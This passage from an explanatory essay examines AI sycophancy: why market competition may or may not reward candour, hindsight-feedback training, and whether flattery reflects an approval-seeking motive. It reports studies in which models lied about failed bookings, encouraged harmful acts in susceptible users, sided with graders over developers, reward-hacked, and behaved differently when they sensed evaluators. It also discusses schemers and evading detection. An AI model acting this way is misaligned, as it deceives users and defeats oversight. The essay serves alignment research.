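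Companies have also moved in different directions. On each company's own tests, OpenAI's sycophancy score fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while xAI's roughly tripled between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. The industry average can stay level even when individual companies change a great deal. Such large changes would be surprising if the market held every company close to one level, although the two companies used different tests.

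Even the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 depends on the measure. The table combines OpenAI's score with rates calculated from Cheng and colleagues' counts:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Advice: endorsements among replies with a clear position | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Advice: endorsements among all replies | 19.4% | 39.3% |
| Harmful actions: endorsements among replies with a clear position | 67.4% | 56.6% |
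| Harmful actions: endorsements among all replies | 14.5% | 4.4% |

Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, while OpenAI used a more recent one. OpenAI's GPT-5 score in the table is for its fast model.

On ordinary requests for advice, GPT-5 took a clear position about twice as often as GPT-4o and sided with the user just as reliably when it did. On harmful actions, it took a clear position about a third as often as GPT-4o and sided with the user less. A model that endorses a user's plan to forge a signature can embarrass its company, but one that takes a user's side in a family argument rarely attracts attention. Public disapproval may therefore limit sycophancy mainly where other people would notice it, though two models from one company are too few to establish that.

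## When competition rewards accuracy instead

Flattery can drive users away as well as attract them. An investor whose chatbot praises a bad plan may lose money, blame the chatbot and switch to a rival. If enough people react this way, a company earns more from an accurate chatbot than from an agreeable one, and competition reduces sycophancy.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell where a chatbot will be useful. Before each decision in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants could ask to use a chatbot for that task instead of a later one. They asked more often in tasks where users later found it useful and enjoyable, but no more often in tasks where it pushed people further towards their initial leanings. The ordinary chatbot also moderated choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among others. Regular users may differ from others in many ways, but we would expect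 the opposite result if long use made people easier to flatter.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) makes the general argument about newspapers, with an economic model in which readers rely on news to make a decision and newspapers earn advertising money from each reader. If readers want the truth and owners want only profit, even a monopoly reports accurately. If the owner also wants to sway readers towards one party, a monopoly may distort the news and accept a smaller audience. With two newspapers, every reader picks the less distorted one, so each paper keeps distorting less than its rival until neither distorts the news at all, even if both owners support the same party.

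### Companies with different aims

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI companies. In their theory, it is enough for some weighted average of the companies' aims to come close to the user's own benefit, even if no single company wants what the user wants. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull.

Their example is a doctor who uses chatbots made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. With invented numbers for one patient, the values might be:

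| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drug B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Although neither company values the drugs as the doctor does, the average of their values equals the patient's benefit in both rows, because one company's gain from a sale is the other's loss.

Suppose the doctor tries both chatbots and then keeps the one that serves her patients better. At first, both recommend drug A. If company B's chatbot recommended drug B instead, the doctor would keep that chatbot, and company B would gain 0.8. Company A would lose 0.4 if its own chatbot made the same change, but it is enough for one company to gain. In general, if the doctor could do better, perfect advice would raise the weighted average of the companies' values, so at least one company would gain by offering it. The market is therefore stable only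 when she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned chatbot. If the weighted average differs from her true benefit by up to ε, she may end up as much as 2ε worse off.

Collina and colleagues prove two other results for a user who consults every chatbot before she decides. If a perfectly aligned chatbot could teach her which action is best, she does nearly as well with the misaligned ones. The second result allows her to make random mistakes, as long as she is more likely to choose better options. She still does nearly as well as possible if what she knows and what the chatbots know largely overlap.

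To test whether the averaging condition is realistic, researchers asked a language model to rate films as an average viewer would, using 100 different wordings of the instruction. Measured against human ratings, the best weighted average of the 100 sets of ratings had about 71% less squared error than the best single set. In simulated markets with up to six companies, adding a second company usually improved the user's outcome considerably. Different errors can therefore cancel out, though rewording an instruction is a weak substitute for the differences between real companies.

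Averaging across models may not cancel out sycophancy, because the models may share it. If two companies both value the user's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 when she keeps chatting, every weighted average of their aims includes the same bonus. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares 54 models with its own sycophantic chatbot and finds that they were, on average, about as sycophantic, so a simple average of them would keep the bias.

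The companies in this theory also care about what the user does, not whether she picks their product. Real chatbot companies earn money when users pick their products. In the newspaper model, that motive keeps papers honest only because readers pick the most accurate one.

### If users misjudge their own benefit

The guarantee depends on a user who recognises better advice. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that she uses the chatbots optimally and draws correct conclusions from their answers. The variant with random mistakes relaxes this assumption only a little, because random mistakes do not favour flattery.

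Suppose a candid chatbot is worth 0.70 to a user and a flattering one 0.55, but flattery makes her overestimate the second by 0.25. She therefore values it at 0.80 and picks it. A company that switched to candour would attract nobody, so the market can settle on flattering chatbots worth 0.55 to her, even if the average of the companies' aims exactly matches her interests.

Adapting the same proof shows that if flattery can raise her estimate by at most k, and affects only which chatbot she picks, she loses at most k or 2ε, whichever is larger. She would notice any gap larger than k despite the flattery, and the original argument then applies. Competition therefore protects her only from errors too large for flattery to hide.

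Compliments alone need not cause this loss. A company could win the user back by adding the same compliments to the candid advice, which would give it a perceived value of 0.95. But if she approves of the other advice because it agrees with her, the company cannot match it without changing what the candid advice says. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest, though, that people enjoy the validation more than the one-sided facts.

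### Personalised and anonymous models

Users also differ. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares personalised models, which can treat each user differently, with anonymous models, which follow the same policy for everyone. A chatbot that remembers its users is personalised, while a model that anyone can download is anonymous.

With personalised models, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the companies have. This requires each company's aims to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's benefit to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Under the same conditions, anonymous models can fail completely.

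The paper's counterexample has two companies and two users. Each user acts on the truth if they learn it and takes a safe option if they don't. In a version with simpler numbers, company 1 gains one point if user 1 acts on the truth and two points if user 2 takes the safe option. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. With anonymous models, if both companies stay silent, both users take the safe option and each company gets two points. If either company reveals the truth, both users learn it and each company gets only one point, so both stay silent.

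With personalised models, company 1 can tell user 1 privately, and company 2 can tell user 2. Each company then gets one point instead of two, but would get none if it went silent again. Competition has made the companies worse off and the users better off.

Personalisation also protects existing users when someone with unusual preferences joins the market. With anonymous models, such a newcomer can ruin the outcome for everyone. Collina and colleagues do prove guarantees for anonymous models under a stronger condition, that companies' aims are weighted combinations of users' benefits. On US survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as companies, that condition fitted about 30–40% worse than the weaker one.

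These results again assume that every user chooses optimally. If users prefer chatbots that agree with them, personalisation lets a company learn how much agreement each person wants and supply it. Memory features that let a chatbot meet a user's real needs also let it avoid saying things the user doesn't want to hear.

### Why rational users can reward agreement

People might reward agreement even if they want accuracy rather than flattery. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models readers who want accurate news but do not know which newspapers are good. A report that fits what a reader already believes makes the newspaper seem more reliable, so newspapers slant their reports towards readers' beliefs, even when this makes everyone worse off. The slant is smaller when readers are more likely to get independent evidence of the truth.

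A simplified example shows how this would work for a chatbot. Suppose a user is 80% sure that her business plan will succeed. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is right 90% of the time or a useless one that is right half the time. An expert would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a useless chatbot 50% of the time. If she believes the answer is sincere, agreement should raise her confidence that the chatbot is an expert from 50% to 60%, and disagreement should lower it to 34%.

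Now suppose the chatbot is an expert and its analysis points to failure. Given her prior belief, the plan has a 69% chance of failing. If she later learns what happened, she should be 64% confident that the chatbot is an expert if it was right, and 17% if it was wrong. Her confidence would then average about 50% after a candid warning, compared with 31% after false agreement. But false agreement is better for the chatbot's reputation if she never finds out, so candour is the better choice overall only if she has more than a 58% chance of learning the truth. Candour is hardest to sustain with confident users, who may need it most. If she had started out only 60% sure of her plan, a 19% chance of learning the truth would have been enough.

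In Mullainathan and Shleifer's 2005 model of the news market, readers instead enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. If readers share the same beliefs, competition lowers prices, but every newspaper slants the same way. If readers disagree, newspapers divide them up and cater to each group. Someone who read papers from both sides could still work out the truth. Comparing sources works less well against sycophancy, because two chatbots that defer to the user will both slant towards her view. She would have to hide her opinion, or ask one of them as if she held the opposite view.

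Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) finds a similar problem inside firms. An employer who cannot check a worker's findings may judge them by how well they match a manager's opinion. The worker then has a reason to report what the manager probably thinks, even if the manager wants the truth. Stronger rewards encourage the worker to investigate harder but also to conform more. A paid rater creates the same incentive if she marks a chatbot's answer against her own opinion, but not if she looks up the correct answer.

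### What decides the direction

Together, these models suggest when candour should pay. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user brings a company an immediate gain in approval worth a. There is a chance q that the error comes to light and that someone traces it to the chatbot. This takes T months, and each month a share r of customers would have stayed with the company anyway. The person who chooses the chatbot bears a share s of the harm. If she bore all of it, the company would lose business worth L. Candour pays when

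q × rᵀ × s × L > a.

The delay matters because a customer who has already left for other reasons cannot punish the company by leaving. The values below are invented, with r = 0.9 and L = 10:

| Setting | Gain from agreeing (a) | Chance of discovery (q) | Months until discovery (T) | Chooser's share of harm (s) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Business purchasing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
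| Personal advice | 1 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

With these values, candour pays in coding and business purchasing but not in personal advice.

In coding, a program that a chatbot wrongly approves often fails as soon as someone runs it, and the person who asked has to fix it. Goedecke reports that OpenAI's o3, which served programmers, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which fits this account, although the two models differed in other ways. But a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and someone who cannot read code may believe a false claim that the work is finished. Arena's new Alignment Index, which penalises such claims, could make them easier for customers to discover.

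In business purchasing, the buyer and the user are often different people. An employer gets no pleasure from compliments to its staff, so a provider gains less by making its chatbot agreeable. Collina and colleagues mention an employer that signs a contract with one provider after a trial period, which is close to their model of a user who picks the best chatbot. Such an employer can test chatbots on old cases with known outcomes to find errors before it signs. But if it chooses by surveying its staff, the choice again depends on users' approval, and an executive who buys a chatbot to review her own strategy is in the position of Prendergast's manager. Data on contract renewals would show how often each of these happens. Without such data, the argument that business buyers reward accuracy rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

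Competition does much less to protect users from approval-seeking when they ask for personal advice. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never learns how staying would have turned out. If an agreeing chatbot makes someone less willing to make amends after a quarrel, as Cheng and colleagues found, the other person is harmed too but has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

Some harms may even bring users back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing AI with a neutral one that offers several perspectives, and reports that the effect in its title develops over time. A user who starts to find her friends tiring might blame them instead of the chatbot and talk to it more. If so, the harm would raise the company's retention figures.

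Other users notice the flattery and leave. Noshin and colleagues describe people who tried to customise ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, felt that this made it less intelligent, and stopped using AI for emotional matters. When such users leave, the company loses some business, but it also loses critics of flattery from later product tests. The remaining users may rate flattery higher than the original group would have.

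### Feedback after the outcome

Companies could also change what they measure. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on feedback that evaluators gave after seeing the consequences of the advice. They argue that immediate feedback depends on people's predictions of how the advice will turn out, which a chatbot can make too optimistic. For example, a shopper is pleased with a chatbot that tells her a television has 8K resolution, until she discovers that the television doesn't have it.

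Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and bad advice could harm people, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A chatbot advised a simulated customer, who then decided whether to buy something. Another model judged whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and a simulated evaluator compared two such experiences and gave feedback. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot gain by raising the customer's hopes, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what it told her.

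In simulated shopping, training on immediate feedback raised customers' ratings but reduced their actual benefit. Training on hindsight feedback raised both. Two hundred people then tried two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and participants rated the service again.

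| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this, and a company that compared only those ratings would have had a slight reason to pick the worse chatbot. The better chatbot's immediate ratings were almost as high, so at least in this setting a company could switch measures without displeasing its users.

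The benefits of training on hindsight extended only modestly to sycophancy in other settings. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight 0.667. These differences are small, but any improvement is encouraging because the training covered only shopping.

Shopping is also an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Simulating the consequences of a divorce or a career change would require far more guesswork, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate methods. Hindsight can also be biased. If a chatbot persuades someone that she was right in a quarrel, she may still think so a year later and rate the advice highly.

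Weighting long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do after the flattering GPT-4o update, would use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, but those outcomes can take longer to appear than the gap between updates. In GPT-4o's first year, major updates came roughly every ten weeks. If advice takes six months to prove good or bad, the model will have been updated twice by then, and the user will have talked to several versions.

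People who leave also drop out of the average rating. If 40 of 100 users rate a chatbot 2 out of 5 and leave, and the other 60 rate it 4.5, the average for the whole group is 3.5, but a later survey of those who stayed would give 4.5. A company could correct for this by following up with former users or by counting departures as dissatisfaction. Neither correction would capture the harm to a user's friends or partner, because the company never surveys them.

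## Whether selected agreeableness becomes a motive to seek approval

Ratings, sales and renewals depend on how a model behaves, whatever its reasons, so a history of selection for agreeableness cannot show why the model flatters users. The reason matters because it affects how the model will behave in situations that no evaluator has tested.

### Three causes of the same flattery

An agreeable answer could come from a fixed style. The model has learned to open with praise and take the user's side, much as it has learned to write in paragraphs, and cues in the conversation trigger the habit. The answer could also come from a sincere aim to help combined with a bias towards agreement, where the model overestimates how often users are right or how much encouragement helps them. Or the model could have an approval-seeking motive and flatter users because it expects a reward.

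These causes predict different behaviour once flattery, approval and the user's interests come apart:

| Situation | Fixed style | Biased helper | Approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will reward harsh criticism | Mostly goes on praising | Becomes franker, if it thinks criticism will help her | Becomes harsh, whether or not the work deserves it |
| A separate grader rewards praise that the user does not want | Does not change | Sides with the user | Sides with the grader |
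| The work has a flaw that the evaluator cannot detect | Praises it as usual | Reports the flaw if it notices, perhaps too gently | Hides the flaw |
| Nobody will rate the answer | Praises it as usual | Behaves as usual | Has no reason to flatter, unless it acts as if someone might be rating it |

The predictions follow from the definitions, not from experiments. They suggest that asking a chatbot for criticism is a poor test of motive, because both a biased helper and an approval-seeker may become more frank when asked. A better test is one where the grader and the user are in conflict.

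Real models may combine these causes. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an assistant that intends to follow instructions but whose training has led it to believe that users want whatever training rewards. It would look like an approval-seeker in most tests, but unlike an approval-seeker, it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

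### Cotra's sycophant

Before ChatGPT was released, Cotra (2021) illustrated the worry about approval-seekers in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* with an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions; and Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child can judge them only by what they say and do in a trial, and all three kinds can pass. Developers are in a similar position when they train a model by rewarding its outward behaviour.

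Training may not settle which kind they get. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on pictures of red objects that all have the same shape, each labelled a "thneeb". The network would probably apply the name to anything red, though most people would assume it refers to the shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so further training on them would not replace one with the other. Similarly, "help the user" and "win the user's approval" fit the training data equally well wherever users approve of what helps them.

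Cotra's Sycophant is much more dangerous than a chatbot that overpraises essays. An approval-seeking financial adviser might put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. If evaluators found out and penalised this, the model might learn to look after customers' interests or it might learn to cover its tracks, and Cotra sees no clear way to tell which had happened. Cotra's later *Without specific countermeasures* examines a single powerful model trained with human feedback on many kinds of work at once.

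Cotra also set out the optimists' replies. Models might have no long-term goals and act largely out of habit. Rewarding honest answers that people can check might produce a model that also answers honestly when people can't check. Developers could reward some Sycophants for exposing others. In 2021 both sides relied mainly on intuition, because the models in question did not exist.

### The behavioural selection model

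In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a more systematic way to predict what a model will want, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", meaning any part of a model's internal processing that drives its actions, such as a habit or a goal. The central claim is that patterns gain influence if they cause behaviour that gets them selected. For a chatbot trained on ratings, this would work as follows:

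1. A pattern affects an answer, for example by adding a compliment.
2. The compliment pleases the user, who gives a high rating.
3. The training program treats the rating as a reward and strengthens the patterns that produced the answer.
4. The strengthened pattern has more influence on later answers and, if the company releases the model, on how it behaves in use.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw these steps as a causal graph and classify motives by where the model's goal appears in it. Fitness-seekers want selection itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. An approval-seeking motive is fitness-seeking if approval decides the reward. Schemers want something that selection makes possible, usually long-term power, and please evaluators to get it. Mixtures, which they call "kludges", combine many narrower motives that happened to earn reward in training, such as a liking for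 flattering people. The fixed style is a mixture, and so is the biased helper if its good intentions and its bias together score well.

In their ideal forms, fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures all behave alike in training, so that behaviour isn't enough to predict which will emerge. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour a simple goal that applies everywhere. The goal "get a high score" can earn reward on every task, whereas a habit of complimenting essays earns it only on essays. This would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. But a schemer also has to keep track of why it is pleasing evaluators and whether that still serves its long-term goal. This extra reasoning is never used in training, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

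Fitness-seekers can pursue different kinds of success. Redwood Research distinguishes models that seek reward for a single action, reward for a whole episode (a set of actions that share one reward), or influence over the released model. For a chatbot, these aims might be a thumbs-up for this reply, a satisfied user at the end of the conversation, and getting through the launch review. A chatbot that sought only the thumbs-up would flatter a tester even if it knew that the flattery would stop the release, while one that sought to influence the released model would not.

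That difference matters for how developers respond to what they find. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system, to see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. If developers keep rejecting models that accept, they may end up with models that decline because they want to be released.

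Such screening can make the average candidate model safer while leaving problems that are harder to find. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 candidates include 70 biased helpers, 25 approval-seekers whose behaviour in tests reveals their motive, and five approval-seekers whose behaviour conceals it. A test catches 90% of the open approval-seekers and 10% of the hidden ones, and rejects no helpers. On average, 77 models remain, and seven of them are approval-seekers, so the share of approval-seekers falls from 30% to 9%. But the hidden kind now makes up 64% of the approval-seekers, up from 17% before the test.

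Using the same test as a training signal would be riskier, because training could make approval-seeking harder to detect without making it less common. Redwood Research expects competition to tempt companies to do this. If training keeps producing visibly misaligned models, a company can release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score to train GPT-5 is a mild case of training against a warning sign, though a franker model would also get a lower score.

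Redwood Research considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real motives to be less pure than the theory's ideal types. It is also hard to know how closely a trained model's motives will match what training rewards. One of the theory's authors has since stressed that it leaves out reflection, which could lead a model to revise its own aims and could matter more than selection. It also leaves out cultural change, such as ideas that spread between copies of a model through shared memory. Even for the motives it does cover, the theory is a better guide to which are possible than to how likely each one is.

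### Selection by customers

An approval-seeking motive could gain influence through the market as well as through training, if companies keep and copy the model versions that have it. This is an inference from Mallen and Shlegeris's work, not a claim they make.

Customers' choices between finished models carry little information, however. Picking one of ten candidates conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so five such choices in a year convey at most about 17 bits. That is far too little to build an ability to work out what evaluators want, so these choices could only favour models that already had it. Training on millions of individual ratings conveys much more, so customers are most likely to affect a model's motives when the company uses their ratings as a reward.

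Differences between customers would strengthen this effect. If 80% of users like flattery and 20% dislike it, a chatbot that flatters everyone pleases 80%, while one that correctly judges what each user likes could please them all. Selection would then favour models that adapt to each user. But a more elaborate habit, such as praising people who seem to want praise, would win just as much approval as a motive to seek approval would. The motive has an advantage only when the model meets a new kind of evaluator for whom it has no habit.

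### Training on simulated users' feedback

An early experiment showed that models readily learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, already safety-trained model. In each round, the model held many conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the especially good and bad ratings. The conversations began from 128,000 starting points and covered therapy-like talks, bookings, advice on risky actions, and politics.

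The model learned harmful ways to win approval within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model either tried to talk users out of the trip or told them that the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error. In the therapy-like talks, simulated users gave high ratings when the model supported a harmful wish, and it learned to encourage drug use and violence.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent, which made them easier to identify than real people would be, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed this hint.

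Harm aimed at so few people is hard to detect with averages. If 2% of users are susceptible, a check of 500 random conversations would include only about ten with a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model still steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

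The results rule out a style that treats all users alike, but they do not establish an approval-seeking motive, because a habit triggered by signs of gullibility would produce the same pattern. The researchers also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and only rarely stated an openly harmful aim. Taken at face value, this looks more like a helper with badly distorted judgement than a model pursuing ratings. But Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

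The main result also held for Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it was not tested with real users. Collecting feedback from real people over repeated rounds would have been costly and, for conversations about drugs or violence, possibly unethical.

In another 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained models on a sequence of tasks to see whether they would progress from sycophancy to reward tampering, or interfering with the process that assigns a model's score. According to Williams and colleagues, tampering occurred only in very rare cases, even though the sequence was carefully designed to bring it out. The step from sycophancy to tampering therefore seems possible but far from automatic.

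### Evidence for a shallower trait

If an approval-seeking motive caused most sycophancy, sycophancy should increase when training begins to reward approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. It finds that sycophancy appears to arise mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from examples of good answers. Both stages come before the model learns from people's preferences between answers. This timing fits a habit copied from text better than a strategy for winning ratings.

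Preference training can still add to the habit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case where training on preferred and rejected answers from a real development process increased agreement as a side effect. The data were largely neutral but had not been fully cleared of references to sycophancy. Companies can keep and copy an agreeable model whether its agreeableness began in pre-training or later, so market selection does not depend on the habit's origin. But this history gives less reason to expect a motive to seek approval.

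Researchers have also looked for sycophancy inside models. While a model processes text, its internal state is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers find a "direction" for a behaviour by taking the average state when the behaviour is present and subtracting the average state when it is absent. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the model's state as it writes, to make the behaviour more or less likely.

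Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly when no user had suggested an answer. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, for instance, the model can agree or give the right answer, with or without exaggerated praise for the user.

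In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed separate from both throughout. Steering could change each behaviour with little effect on the others, and other model families showed similar results. A model can therefore agree with a false claim while internally representing that agreement differently from agreement with a true one.

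These results are evidence against a single mechanism that controls both sycophantic agreement and praise, since reducing one should then have reduced the other. A shared motive is still possible, because someone who wants to be liked can use compliments and agreement as separate tactics, and would still want to be liked if they couldn't give compliments. The directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found may correspond to these tactics, and a motive, if there is one, may be elsewhere in the model.

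The degree of separation also varies between models and kinds of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The directions for the two were much the same in Gemma-3-12B but more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, steering them separately reduced sycophancy more precisely than steering along a single combined direction.

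Steering is not always so precise. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama-3-8B about 25 topics, presenting each side as the user's opinion. On seven topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took, averaging 93% agreement. Steering it towards disagreement reduced this agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

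Buchan derived the steering direction from agreement in general, while Vennemeyer and colleagues used separate directions for true and false agreement, which may explain why their results differed. Both found that the models represented the two kinds of agreement differently. Steering easily reduced agreement on matters like cats and dogs, which suggests a shallow habit of saying yes, at least in a small model prompted to respond as a friend. We can infer little from this about larger models in long conversations.

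### When models side with the grader

The evidence of a motive is stronger in coding. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study by Anthropic, among others, for the finding that models trained on overt reward hacking became more misaligned on prompts unlike those in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Explicitly telling a model during training that it may exploit the scoring, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly prevents this spread, apparently because the cheating no longer conflicts with what the developer asked for.

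Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, then tested directly for a motive. They changed what a model believed its grader wanted and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. To change the belief, they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's wishes as fact. Stating those wishes in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might have recognised the test.

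The researchers also had to separate obeying the grader from serving the user. A model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted a certain behaviour and the user or developer wanted the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should show more of the behaviour than the second if the model follows the grader, and less if it serves the user or developer. In a trial with models deliberately trained to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party.

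In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used two versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
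| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader did. The later version of the model followed the grader much more closely, and often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. The trend also appeared in harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more willing to follow any authority in the documents.

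Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A fixed style or a sincere aim to help would not easily explain such results, because the model's behaviour depended on what it thought would earn reward. The results could still come from a fitness-seeker or a schemer, since the method does not show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

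These findings also have limits as evidence about chatbots. The o3 versions had not received the safety training a released model would get. The documents may have differed in ways that influenced the model, although the researchers matched their number, length and tone. The graders were programs that scored code, not people who enjoy agreement. Højmark and colleagues say a model may use rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. If so, the same model could have a fixed agreeable style in conversation and an approval-seeking motive when it writes code.

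Sycophancy and attention to evaluators seem to be linked. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, trained four open models on examples of sycophantic answers. They then tested whether the models could distinguish an ordinary user's text from text in the style of an AI researcher, a possible sign of a test. All four models improved, three of them by a statistically significant amount. Yet their scores on several measures of misalignment, including willingness to lie, rose by less than five percentage points.

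Sycophancy training made the models more sensitive to who might be evaluating them, as an approval-seeker would need to be, without making them much worse in other ways. Baek and colleagues suggest that some apparent scheming in safety tests may be sycophancy towards the researchers, with models acting out what they think the researchers hope to find. Looking inside GPT-OSS-20B did not settle the matter, because steering with features linked to sycophancy increased the model's sensitivity to signs of a test about as much as steering with features linked to scheming. Baek and colleagues do not rule out scheming.

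The method that Højmark and colleagues used for code could help identify why chatbots flatter users in conversation. Researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that raters reward praise while users want criticism, teach another copy the reverse, and ask both to review the same essays. If the flattery were a fixed style, both copies would write similar reviews. A biased helper would lean towards what users wanted, while an approval-seeker would write what raters rewarded.

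## Whether the commercial explanation should lower or raise concern

If sycophancy is a product setting, it may seem to belong with prices and subscription terms, not with the failures that worry alignment researchers. The reassuring argument runs:

1. Companies can set how agreeable their models are.
2. What companies can set, they control.
3. Alignment problems concern what developers cannot control.
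4. So sycophancy is not an alignment problem, and its spread is no reason to worry more about alignment.

People who accept the commercial explanation do not always find it reassuring. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that chatbots are sycophantic because of companies' for-profit decisions, not because of anything in the technology. He concludes that governments, having failed to regulate social media, should regulate chatbots. Goedecke also worries about sycophancy, whether or not companies intend it. When readers objected that a dark pattern has to be deliberate, he answered that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps a customer just as well as a hidden button does.

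The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closer to the reassuring conclusion. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he argues that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient and helpful AI, even to the point of making it "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He sees this as domestication, the opposite of a process that would make AI selfish. He accepts that models selected for engagement may harm people, as cigarettes do, but attributes this to human intentions such as profit. His reassurance is about AI systems that seek power, and he does not claim that flattery is harmless.

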